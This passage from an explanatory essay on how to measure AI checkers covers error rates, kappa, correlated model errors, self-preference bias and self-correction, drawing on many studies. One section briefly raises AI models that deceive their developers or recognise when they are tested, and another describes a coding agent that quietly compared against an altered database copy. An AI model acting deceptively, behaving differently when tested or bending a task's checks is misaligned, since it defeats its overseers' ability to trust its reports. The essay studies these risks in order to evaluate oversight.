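The researchers then had a second model revise each plan in response to the flags and sent the revision back to the checker, for up to five rounds. With Gemini 2.5 in both roles, the checker flagged 89% of the mistakes, and 99% of its flags were right. The "up to 90% recall and 100% precision" in the paper's summary combines figures from different checkers. GPT o4-mini caught 90% of the mistakes in one pairing, but a fifth of its flags there were wrong. DeepSeek-R1's flags were always right, but it missed about a third of the mistakes.

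The models did well because many of the mistakes were visible in the text. For example, you don't need to see the kitchen to know that a microwave can't be switched off if it isn't on. The models failed where the list left something out. In one record, the person puts a plate on the dining table, picks up a plate and puts it on the table. A model flagged the second pick-up as unnecessary, but the person was fetching a second plate. Anyone watching would have seen two plates, but both were listed only as "Plate". Numbering them would probably have prevented the error without the need for a camera.

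The checkers also missed waste that showed only over many steps, such as picking up an object long before using it. That information was in the text, so a camera wouldn't obviously have helped. The labels also limit these results, because people can disagree about whether an action was necessary. And the models were checking whether a plan made sense; they would have needed a picture of the table to check that the robot had made the sandwich.

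### Claims with no agreed measurement

For some claims, nobody knows what to measure. AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, includes many such claims. Suppose a paper argues that a training method will stop future models from deceiving their developers. Those models don't exist yet, so nobody can test the method on them. Even when they exist, a model that behaves well in a test may be honest, or it may be deceptive and able to recognise that it is being tested.

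The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about whether AI systems could safely take over such research, distinguishes two ways to evaluate it. People can evaluate the output by reading the argument, looking for gaps and running any experiments it suggests. Or they can evaluate the process that produced it by asking how developers trained the system, how well it does on problems with known answers, and whether anything suggests that it is holding back or misleading them. A pharmacist who can't tell from a thermometer's display whether it is right evaluates the process when she asks who calibrated it.

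Evaluating the process is most useful where evaluating the output is hardest. But it assumes that a system with a good record on problems with known answers will also do well on problems without them, which is also hard to test. We can make this assumption about thermometers because physics explains why one that works at 4 °C and 8 °C will also work at 6 °C. Nobody has a comparable theory for why a model that is good at checking proofs would also be good at judging arguments about future AI systems.

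Carlsmith thinks the difficulty affects only part of the field. Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models, and people can evaluate this work about as well as they evaluate biology. He uses "conceptual research" for work that experiments and formal proofs do little to help evaluate. Even Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because astronomers could test its predictions.

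One critic objects that ordinary science also depends on this kind of judgment. He found that published figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers differ by a factor of about ten. Repeating the experiments would give the same two figures. He thinks one of them measures how fast the chemical leaves the gap between the cells, which the experimenters had assumed was the same as the rate of reabsorption. Reading A-Lab's graphs required similar judgment, since a second X-ray of the tin compound would have matched the first. Carlsmith replies that once someone has suggested such an explanation, further experiments can test it. For the most speculative claims about alignment, there may be no such experiment.

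Another objection is that AI systems may speed up work on capability much more than work on alignment, however hard people try to automate both. A company can tell whether its AI systems have become more capable from objective results such as revenue, but whether they are aligned depends in the end on human judgment, which may be faulty. Companies can also try again after failing to make a system more capable, while a failure of alignment in a very powerful system might be permanent. Carlsmith largely agrees that work on capability could speed up much more, so he wants people to be able to slow it down.

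The contrast is real, but measurements can mislead too. Many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which was supposed to measure capability objectively, turned out to be flawed. Revenue is harder to dispute, but it also rises when a company advertises more. Still, errors in such measures tend to come to light, because customers try the product and competitors run their own tests. An unsound argument about how a future system will behave may go uncorrected until someone builds the system.

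An AI checker can be useful here when it finds something wrong, because a reader can verify the finding. For example, if a model flags that an argument assumes the system can't recognise a test, the reader can check the argument for that assumption. A report that nothing is missing gives the reader nothing specific to check, so they can rely only on how often the model has found gaps that people already knew about.

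## Measuring an AI checker against known answers

An organisation that uses a checker can't verify every verdict itself, or it wouldn't need the checker. It has to rely on the checker's record, which someone can establish by testing the checker on cases with known answers.

### How to run the test

The library's trial with publication dates was a small test of this kind. A full test has five steps:

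1. Decide what counts as a right answer, including how far a number may be off, and what the checker will receive on the job. It may get only the claim, or also documents, tools or a reference answer. A reference answer is one that someone has established independently, so that the checker can compare it with the answer it is grading.
2. Collect cases like the ones the checker will meet on the job, and find out which are right without using the checker.
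3. Give the checker the cases without revealing which are right or who produced them, and make sure it can't look this up.
4. Record every verdict, and count "I can't tell" separately.
5. Count each kind of mistake.

The second step usually takes the most work. Asking people which answers they prefer is a poor guide to correctness on harder tasks, as *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) points out.

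The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. The likelihood ratio is one minus the false rejection rate, divided by the false acceptance rate.

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead. Like the Fleiss' kappa for SAFE's human raters, it corrects agreement for chance, but it compares only two sets of verdicts, here the checker's and the known answers:

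kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

The test needs many wrong answers. A checker that rejects all 50 wrong answers in a test could still have a false acceptance rate of 6%, because a checker with that rate has about a 5% chance of rejecting all 50. If it rejects all 1,000 in a larger test, the corresponding upper limit on the rate is 0.3%.

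### Grading 4,530 answers about solar cells

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, ran such a test on claims that depend on physical measurements. They took 45,441 records of measured solar cells made with perovskites, a family of crystals, and generated 755 questions from them, such as how many papers report cells above a certain efficiency or what the median efficiency of a group of cells is. They computed the answers from the records, so nobody had to judge which answers were right.

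Six systems then answered every question in a few sentences. All six used Qwen3-14B, an open model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. One system relied on what the model had learned in training, four searched the literature in different ways, and the last could also query the database of measurements. Of the 4,530 answers, 20.4% were right.

Three models graded these answers: Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model from Anthropic, Qwen3-14B itself, and the smaller Qwen3-8B. Each model graded the answers under three conditions. In one it saw only the question and the answer, in another it also saw the reference answer, and in the other it saw the question, the answer and the material that the answering system had retrieved. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the error rates and the 20.4%.

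| Checker | Extra material | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Kappa | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.982 | About 1,000 | Over 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.576 | 7.5 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.557 | 6.2 | 62% |
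| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.673 | 8.1 | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.226 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.087 | 1.3 | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference answer | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.621 | 5.5 | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 0.248 | 2.2 | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.112 | 1.3 | 26% |

About 924 of the answers were right and 3,606 were wrong. With no extra material, Opus accepted about 640 of the right answers and 400 of the wrong ones, so 62% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 20% of all the answers. Qwen3-14B accepted about 544 right answers and 1,648 wrong ones, so only 25% of the answers it accepted were right.

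Opus's verdicts agreed with the computed truth 84.9% of the time, but a checker that rejected everything would have agreed 79.6% of the time. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Opus accepted 23.0% of the answers, and 20.4% of all answers were right, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.230 × 0.204 + 0.770 × 0.796, or about 66%. Kappa is therefore (0.849 − 0.660) ÷ (1 − 0.660), or about 0.56.

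An acceptance from Opus alone was evidence about measurements it had never seen, presumably because its training text included a lot about solar cells. This counts against the claim that a model with only text can't check anything about the physical world. But four in ten of the answers Opus accepted were wrong, an error rate far too high for publication.

When Han and colleagues had Opus grade a sample of 300 answers a second time with no extra material, it gave the same verdict on 97.3% of them. Most of its mistakes were therefore not random slips, and asking it again would have caught few of them.

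### An average that was right by accident

With the retrieved material, Opus marked 20.8% of the answers as right, very close to the true 20.4%. The percentages were so close because it rejected about 307 right answers and accepted about 321 wrong ones, and the two kinds of mistake almost cancelled. Comparing only the percentages would have made Opus look like an excellent checker despite these mistakes.

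The same thing happened with the 755 answers from the system that could query the database. Opus saw the system's queries and results and estimated the system's accuracy at 52.2%, close to the true figure of 52.6%. But it accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 24.2% of the right ones.

How far the errors cancel depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If 60% of the 4,530 answers had been right and Opus's error rates with retrieved material had stayed the same, Opus would have marked about 44% as right. A research group using it to track a system's progress would have missed much of the improvement.

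Someone who knows a checker's error rates can correct the average. The answers a checker accepts consist of the right ones it doesn't reject and the wrong ones it lets through, and rearranging that gives:

true share right = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) ÷ (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

For Opus with no extra material, the corrected estimate is (23.0 − 11.1) ÷ (100 − 30.7 − 11.1), or 20.4%. This estimate had to be correct because the error rates came from the same answers. On new answers, its accuracy depends on how accurate the error rates are. For Qwen3-14B with no extra material, the denominator is only 13.2, so underestimating the false acceptance rate by one percentage point would raise the estimate from 20% to 26%.

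The correction can also make an estimate worse when the new answers are of a different kind. Without extra material, Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that queried the database, but only 6 to 11% of those from the systems that only searched the literature. It therefore put the database system's accuracy at 66.4%. Correcting that figure with Opus's error rates for all six systems together would give 95%, even further from the true 52.6%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), a paper on building a judge's error rates into such estimates, allows for this by letting the rates differ between parts of the set.

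Opus's likelihood ratio of 6.2 is misleading for the same reason. The figures for the database system imply that Opus accepted about 84% of that system's right answers. It also accepted 46.6% of the wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio for that system is only 1.8. Part of the 6.2 came from Opus accepting more answers from the best system and fewer from the others. Someone who knows that an answer came from the database system therefore learns much less from Opus's acceptance than they would if the ratio were 6.2, just as a pharmacist who knows the night was cool learns nothing from the weather watcher.

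Checkers can also rank systems incorrectly. With no extra material, both Qwen models ranked the system without retrieval first, although it was the worst of the six and only 4.2% of its answers were right. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of that system's wrong answers.

### Why the retrieved passages hardly helped

A checker that received at most eight passages couldn't work out a median over hundreds of papers. On questions that compared two materials or asked about a trend over several years, Opus did no better than chance without the reference answer, with a kappa of at most 0.09. With the reference answer, its kappa was 0.90 for comparisons and 0.92 for trends.

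Opus still accepted 30.0% of the wrong answers to questions about a single paper when it had the passages and 35.0% when it didn't, although these questions should have been easier. A paper on solar cells usually describes several cells, including untreated ones for comparison. If the question asks for the efficiency of the best cell and the answer gives 16.5%, the checker may find 16.5% in a passage but be unable to tell that it is the efficiency of an untreated cell.

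For the database system, the retrieved material also included the queries and up to 50 rows of results, which helped more. Opus's false acceptance rate on these answers fell from 46.6% to 26.0%. For example, it detected that one query had calculated a mean instead of a median, and that another had mixed up lead-free tin cells with cells containing tin and lead.

None of the checkers could query the database, so the study doesn't show how well Opus would have done if it could have calculated a median from the records and compared it with the answer. The system that did have database access still got 47.4% of the questions wrong, but it used a much weaker model.

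Some of the apparent mistakes may also come from the scoring rules. A median counted as right if it was within 5% of the computed value, and a maximum had to come with the correct paper. The checkers received these rules only with the reference answer, and without them a checker might reasonably accept a median that was 6% off. This can't explain all of the drop, since the kappas for trends and comparisons fell from about 0.9 to almost nothing, but it makes the gap between the conditions somewhat larger than it would be if every checker had known the rules.

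The questions, answers and verdicts aren't public, so other researchers can't check the counts. Han and colleagues also used Claude to help write the analysis code, although they say they verified the results.

### What the reference answer contains

A defender of the words-only argument could cite these results as support. With only words to go on, even a very capable model rejected almost a third of the right answers and accepted a ninth of the wrong ones.

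But the reference answer that fixed this was also text, consisting of a number and a tolerance. With it, Opus made almost no mistakes. Opus had lacked information from the measurements, and a line of text was enough to supply it, as with the freezer log.

The records behind the number also needed checking, as *Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics* (2026) describes. A cell's efficiency should match the product of three other quantities in its record: the voltage when no current flows, the current per square centimetre when nothing resists it, and the fill factor, which is the cell's highest power divided by the product of the other two. For a cell with 1.1 volts, 23 milliamps per square centimetre and a fill factor of 0.80, the product is 20.2 milliwatts per square centimetre. Standard light supplies 100 milliwatts per square centimetre, so the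 efficiency should be about 20.2%. The researchers discarded records that were off by more than 5%.

Han and colleagues later found 13 bad records that had got through, with efficiencies well above the best known for their year. At least seven came from papers about cells in indoor or dim light. Six of the 755 reference answers depended on these records. Leaving those questions out changed no kappa by more than 0.005, but even computed answers can be wrong, and comparing records with one another doesn't expose every mistake.

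The critic's better reply is that whoever computed the reference answers did most of the checking. This is true, and it limits where the 0.1% applies. Opus still had to read a few sentences of prose and decide whether they matched the reference answer, which is useful for grading thousands of exam papers or comparing AI systems. But a laboratory that already has the reference answer for a new claim hardly needs an AI checker. For most new claims, the relevant results are those obtained without the reference answer.

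### Questions the checker can't answer itself

Before the solar-cell study, *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar pattern in business and finance. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, such as how a company's accounts should show a two-year lease on telephones, and a full answer to each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing set. Six models answered all 200, and people judged each answer right or wrong. Five of the models then graded the same answers.

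Because the models had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the ones a checker had got right from the ones it had got wrong. These are the kappas for GPT-4o:

| Task | Could GPT-4o answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | A person's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade one answer | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Grade one answer | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
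| Choose the right one of two | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Choose the right one of two | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

When GPT-4o graded answers to questions it couldn't answer itself, its verdicts were unreliable unless it was given a correct reference answer. The small Qwen 2.5 7B graded better with a reference than GPT-4o did without one. Similarly, on the solar-cell answers, Qwen3-14B with a reference had a higher kappa than Opus without one.

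Krumdick and colleagues conclude that you can trust an AI checker only if it can answer the question itself or has a correct reference answer. This is a sensible rule for their questions, where grading an answer mostly means working the problem out again. It doesn't hold in general, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Someone who couldn't find the factors of 8,633 can easily confirm that 89 and 97 are correct by multiplying them.

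A reference only helps if it is correct. The existing set of 40 questions came with answers by GPT-4, and 15 of those answers were wrong or contained invalid reasoning. To test the effect of wrong references, the researchers altered human-written answers so that they looked similar but reached the wrong result. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five checkers' average kappa was 0.69 with a correct human-written reference, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with an altered one. It was 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed were right. So a model can write the references as long as people check them. However, checkers given their own answers as references became more lenient towards their own work.

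Even with a correct reference, the comparison can be difficult. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which every checker receives the reference answer. If a question asks for an expression in its simplest form, an equivalent but unsimplified formula counts as wrong. If the reference lists several acceptable answers, giving one of them is enough. GPT-4.1 judged about 81% of the cases correctly on average, but only 67% of those in mathematics. CompassVerifier-32B, a model trained for this task, averaged about 91%.

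These scores are much lower than Opus's 99.4% agreement on the solar-cell answers, partly because the researchers removed cases on which several models had readily agreed. The models were also older and had to give verdicts without writing out their reasoning. The scores are useful for comparing checkers on hard cases, but not for estimating the error rate on ordinary ones. An organisation whose answers are formulas or long lists should therefore run its own test even if it has reliable references.

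### Choosing the best of several attempts

Other work reports clear gains from AI checkers that have no reference answer. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model attempts the same task several times, another model scores the attempts, and the system submits the highest-scoring one.

An ordinary AI checker might score each attempt from 1 to 5, which often produces ties. Suppose it assigns one attempt a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5, and assigns another 90% and 10%. It would output 4 both times. Kwok and colleagues instead average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. This gives 4.4 and 4.1, so the first attempt ranks higher. They also use a 20-level scale, repeat the scoring, and average the scores for three separate questions: whether the attempt meets all the requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether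 the logs show any errors.

On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 tasks that an AI system carries out by typing commands into a computer, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 83.1% of tasks with a single attempt. When the checker chose among five attempts, the success rate rose to 86.5%, about three more tasks. A perfect choice would have given 92.1%, so the checker achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose from 76.1% to 78.2%, and a perfect choice would have given 84.4%, but the flawed tests in that set make small differences hard to interpret. The gain was larger where single attempts failed more often. With 20 attempts per task by a weaker system on Terminal-Bench, the success rate rose from about 53% to 66%.

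These gains are compatible with the poor results on solar cells, because the checker's task here is easier. It only has to compare attempts, without judging whether any of them is right. If all five attempts fail, it still picks one, and this isn't counted as a false acceptance. GPT-4o's kappas were also higher when it chose between two answers than when it graded one, although Krumdick and colleagues warn that the choice was easier because every pair in their test contained one right and one wrong answer.

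Given one successful and one failed attempt at a Terminal-Bench task, the checker scored the successful one higher in 73 to 78% of cases, depending on the settings. A coin toss would pick the successful one half the time. A checker like this can raise the average success rate because the system has to submit one of the attempts anyway, so a wrong choice does little harm. The same checker would be poorly suited to deciding whether a program is safe to install.

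The checker also had much better evidence than Opus had for most of the solar-cell answers. It read a record of everything the system had done, including the output of every command. In one task, the system had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. The successful attempt let the original query run for five minutes and compared its output with the new query's. The failed attempt gave up on running the original query on the unaltered database, ran it on an altered copy instead, and compared the new query's output with that result. The records showed this difference, and the checker repeatedly pointed it out in its written reasoning.

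The scoring method mattered here too. Over 100 runs, whole-number scores from 1 to 5 put the successful attempt ahead 12 times, tied the two attempts 88 times, and never put the failed one ahead. The average score on the 20-level scale put the successful attempt ahead 77 times and the failed one 23 times. If the system has to submit one of the attempts, 77 is better than the 56 expected from breaking the ties at random. But if someone could look into the tied cases, a checker that produces ties may be more useful than one that is wrong 23 times in 100.

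### Including people in the test

The solar-cell study had no human checkers, so it can't show that a person would have done better. A solar-cell researcher with only the question and the answer would also have had to guess a median over hundreds of papers. On questions about a single paper, the researcher might have noticed more quickly that 16.5% was the efficiency of an untreated cell.

Human verdicts can also be less certain than they look. In Krumdick and colleagues' test, three people judged each answer with the correct reference in front of them, but all three gave the same definite verdict only 54% of the time. The researchers left out the 14% of answers where the judges reached no majority or most of them weren't sure, so the kappas in the table come from the clearer cases.

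In *VADE* (2026), two reviewers, one with a background in finance and one in law, graded 60 answers that an AI checker had already graded. They received the same material as the checker, including the evidence and a reference analysis, but did not see its verdicts. Each answer had about ten points to grade, and the reviewers and the checker agreed on 96.7% of these points (kappa 0.77). An answer passed only if every point passed, so a single disagreement could change the result, and they agreed on only 81.7% of whole answers (kappa 0.63).

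When the two sides disagree, either could be wrong, as with SAFE and its raters. The solar-cell answers would allow a better comparison because their truth doesn't depend on anyone's verdict. Researchers in the field could grade a few hundred of them under the same three conditions as the models, and the results would give a likelihood ratio for each. A fourth condition should let both the researchers and the models query the database, since a careful person would do so before accepting a median.

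## Finding errors the checker shares with what it checks

Suppose a popular repair handbook gives the wrong torque for a bolt, and hundreds of websites have copied the figure. A language model trained on those websites writes maintenance instructions with the same mistake. A second model checks the instructions and passes them because it learned the figure from the same websites.

The strongest practical form of the words-only argument is that the model that writes and the model that checks both learn from text, which can give them the same errors as well as the same facts. When they share an error, the checker's agreement isn't independent evidence. The problem depends on the pairing of author and checker, so a checker may be good at catching one author's mistakes and bad at catching another's.

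### What shared errors do to a check

Suppose the author is wrong on a share *e* of cases, and the checker gives the wrong verdict on the same share. The correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both err on exactly the same cases. Then:

share of cases on which both err = e² + r × e × (1 − e)

The first term is the overlap that unrelated errors would have by chance, and the second is the overlap that the correlation adds. When the author and the checker both err, the author's mistake gets past the check. The table shows the results when *e* is 10%.

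| | r = 0 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Author right, checker accepts | 81% | 86.4% |
| Author right, checker rejects | 9% | 3.6% |
| Author wrong, checker rejects | 9% | 3.6% |
| Author wrong, checker accepts | 1% | 6.4% |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 9 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an accepted answer is right | 98.8% | 93.1% |

The checker's verdict is right on 90% of cases in both columns. It catches nine in ten of the author's mistakes when their errors are unrelated, but only about a third when their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The correlated checker also accepts more answers overall (92.8% instead of 82%), so a company that took frequent approval as a good sign would prefer the checker that misses more mistakes.

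A checker's false acceptance rate measured on one author's answers may not apply to another's. The same checker could pass 10% of the wrong answers written by people and 64% of those from a model that learned from the same texts as the checker.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Two models may both fail a question because it is hard, so it is more informative to check whether they give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same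 company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

These figures don't prove that the models picked up the same error from the same texts. Some wrong options are tempting to anybody. An answer key can also be wrong, in which case good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong.

Shared errors limit how accurate a vote among models can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

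Newer models have the same problem when they act as checkers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which response was better in 400 pairs with known labels. Each model was right on 91 to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were unrelated. At that correlation, the formula above gives about 7.4 for checkers that err on 8% of cases, so the 0.6 in the table is realistic for two leading models.

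Some of that correlation may come from wrong labels. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the models' real errors were unrelated, the apparent errors would still have a correlation of about 0.43, because all three models would usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among weaker models, but those models erred on more than a third of the pairs, so a few wrong labels made little difference. The study measured the correlation between checkers' errors, which could be higher or lower than the correlation between a checker's errors and an author's.

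Statisticians have a formula for how many independent opinions a group of *n* correlated ones is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The three leading models are worth 1.4 independent votes by this measure. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of these, whereas equally accurate independent voters would almost never all be wrong together.

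Choosing models from different companies doesn't prevent shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three models from Google. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of opinions, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. A low correlation can simply mean that a checker makes many errors that the others don't.

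### Whether checkers favour answers like their own

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models grade 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing reference answers. They measured how similar each grader's mistakes were to those of the model it graded on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, adjusting for the agreement that the two models' accuracy alone would produce.

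All nine checkers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% right compared with 41%. After the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy, scores still correlated with the similarity of mistakes, at between 0.35 and 0.65. They also found, across 130 models, that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

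Goel and colleagues point out that they found a correlation and haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores. Kim and colleagues describe how it could. If a checker marks answers by comparing them with its own, it gives credit for every wrong answer it would have given itself. It also marks down right answers to questions it gets wrong. As a result, it overrates weaker models and underrates stronger ones.

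A checker may also accept many of its own mistakes because it accepts many of everyone's. *Verification Mirage* (2026) addressed this by having six models check their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how readily checkers accepted each model's errors, all six still accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found the same tendency between different models, with checkers accepting more wrong answers from models that were more like them.

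How well a checker finds errors also depends on the ability of the model that made them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked solutions to advanced mathematics problems. All three were better at spotting errors in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, than in the work of the other two. GPT-5 was worse at catching Gemini's errors than its own. A capable model's mistakes may get through because they are subtle, and replacing the checker with an equally capable model from another company won't necessarily help.

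### Models that check their own work

A model that checks its own answer is the extreme case, because the writer and the checker learned from exactly the same text. Early researchers were optimistic about self-checking because finding a mistake often seems easier than avoiding one. Two studies of older models showed that many of the reported gains depended on outside help.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. When the researchers used the known answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, and its score on questions that combine several facts rose from 49% to 59%. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, the scores fell to 89%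 and 43% after two rounds. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 76% to 42%.

The comparison favours outside feedback, because revision stops at the first right answer, so a right answer can't be changed to a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, learning that an answer is wrong also rules out an option. But without the known answers, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones on the mathematics problems more often than the reverse, so its reviews lowered its accuracy.

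Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 puzzles that a simple program can check. In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour points so that no two connected points matched. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to stack blocks, and a disguised version replaced the familiar words. The first three columns of results show the share of 100 puzzles solved, and the last two show how GPT-4's verdicts scored.

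| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | A program checks | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 7% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 19% | 15% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97% |

The program's only feedback to GPT-4 was whether its answer was right. Asking the same question up to 15 times without feedback, and keeping any answer the program accepted, worked about as well. Most of the gain therefore came from having a reliable checker.

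These results don't fit the shared-error explanation very well. On graph colouring, GPT-4 caught 93% of the wrong answers, but self-checking failed because it also rejected 113 of the 118 right ones. Self-checking helped only on Blocksworld, where GPT-4 accepted most right plans and rejected most wrong ones. When the researchers disguised the same kind of puzzle with unfamiliar words, GPT-4 rejected nearly every plan.

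A model's errors can also vary from one attempt to the next. In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 got 76.7% of the school mathematics problems right with one answer each and 88.2% when the researchers took the most common of nine answers. But on Stechly and colleagues' puzzles, taking the most common of 15 answers changed the results by only a point or two. Voting removes occasional mistakes but not those a model makes nearly every time, as Opus did on the solar-cell answers.

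Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, often review their work before they answer, so asking them to check it again may add less. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) tested this extra check, which in one case raised Phi-4-reasoning's score on a causal reasoning test from 74.0% to 78.3%. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that whether self-correction works may depend on the task. A survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), found that self-correction without outside feedback had mixed and often negative results, while outside or stronger feedback improved results in every case listed.

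The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is therefore too sweeping for current models, but an outside check still has an advantage. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports that strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from a checker in another model family. We would expect this if careful reasoning removes slips but leaves mistakes that the model can't detect.

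### Empty wording and cheap polish

A checker can also be biased toward the same kind of writing as the author whose work it checks. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that empty wording can lead some AI checkers to accept an answer with no content, even when they have the reference answer, though the frequency varies greatly between checkers. Tests of a checker should therefore include answers that sound right but have no content.

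Human readers have long taken good writing as a sign of careful work. Suppose 80% of sound reports and 20% of unsound ones are well written. Good writing then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of soundness. If a language model can polish any report, and 95% of both kinds become well written, the ratio falls to 1 and good writing is no longer evidence that a report is sound.

Cunningham describes this with a simple model in which a reader sees a signal *s* = *q* + *p*, where *q* is quality and *p* is polish. Better work usually has more polish, so the signal used to be reliable. He argues that when polish becomes easy to produce and everyone's work has a lot of it, the signal becomes less reliable and readers rely more on the author's reputation.

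The equation doesn't quite support this. If every document had the same amount of polish, differences in *s* would reflect only differences in quality, and the signal would be perfect. Cunningham calls his models hasty sketches, and his conclusion holds if we add the assumption either that readers see mostly the polish, as in the example of the reports, or that the amount of polish now depends on who used a language model.

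He also argues that easy checking has the opposite effect, because an unknown author's reputation matters less if a reader can find out directly whether the work is good. But this works only if the checker responds to quality. If it responds to polish, its approval is no more useful as a signal than polish now is.

### Whether people escape

Human checkers share errors too. A mechanic who learned the torque from the handbook will pass the faulty instructions, just as the second model did. Harry Collins's outdated answer about underground detectors was accepted ten years earlier, so a specialist refereeing a paper then would probably have passed it. Goel and colleagues compare their checkers to recruiters, citing research in which recruiters preferred applicants with skills like their own.

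Kohli estimated how independent people's errors are on the same sentences. Each item had labels from 100 people, and groups of ten drawn from these labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This suggests that people are about twice as independent as the models, but it probably overstates their independence. The label chosen by most of the same 100 people counted as correct, so a mistake that most of them made couldn't show up as an error. Drawing labels at random also hides any tendency of people with the same education to make the same mistakes.

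Someone choosing a checker for a model's work also needs to know how often people make the *model's* mistakes, which these studies didn't measure. We have some reason to expect people to share fewer of them, because a mechanic who has seen the bolt snap at the handbook's torque has a source that the websites lacked. But if a mechanic has never fitted one and asks a chatbot for the figure, the check only repeats the model's answer, even though it appears to come from a person.

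### How to test for shared errors

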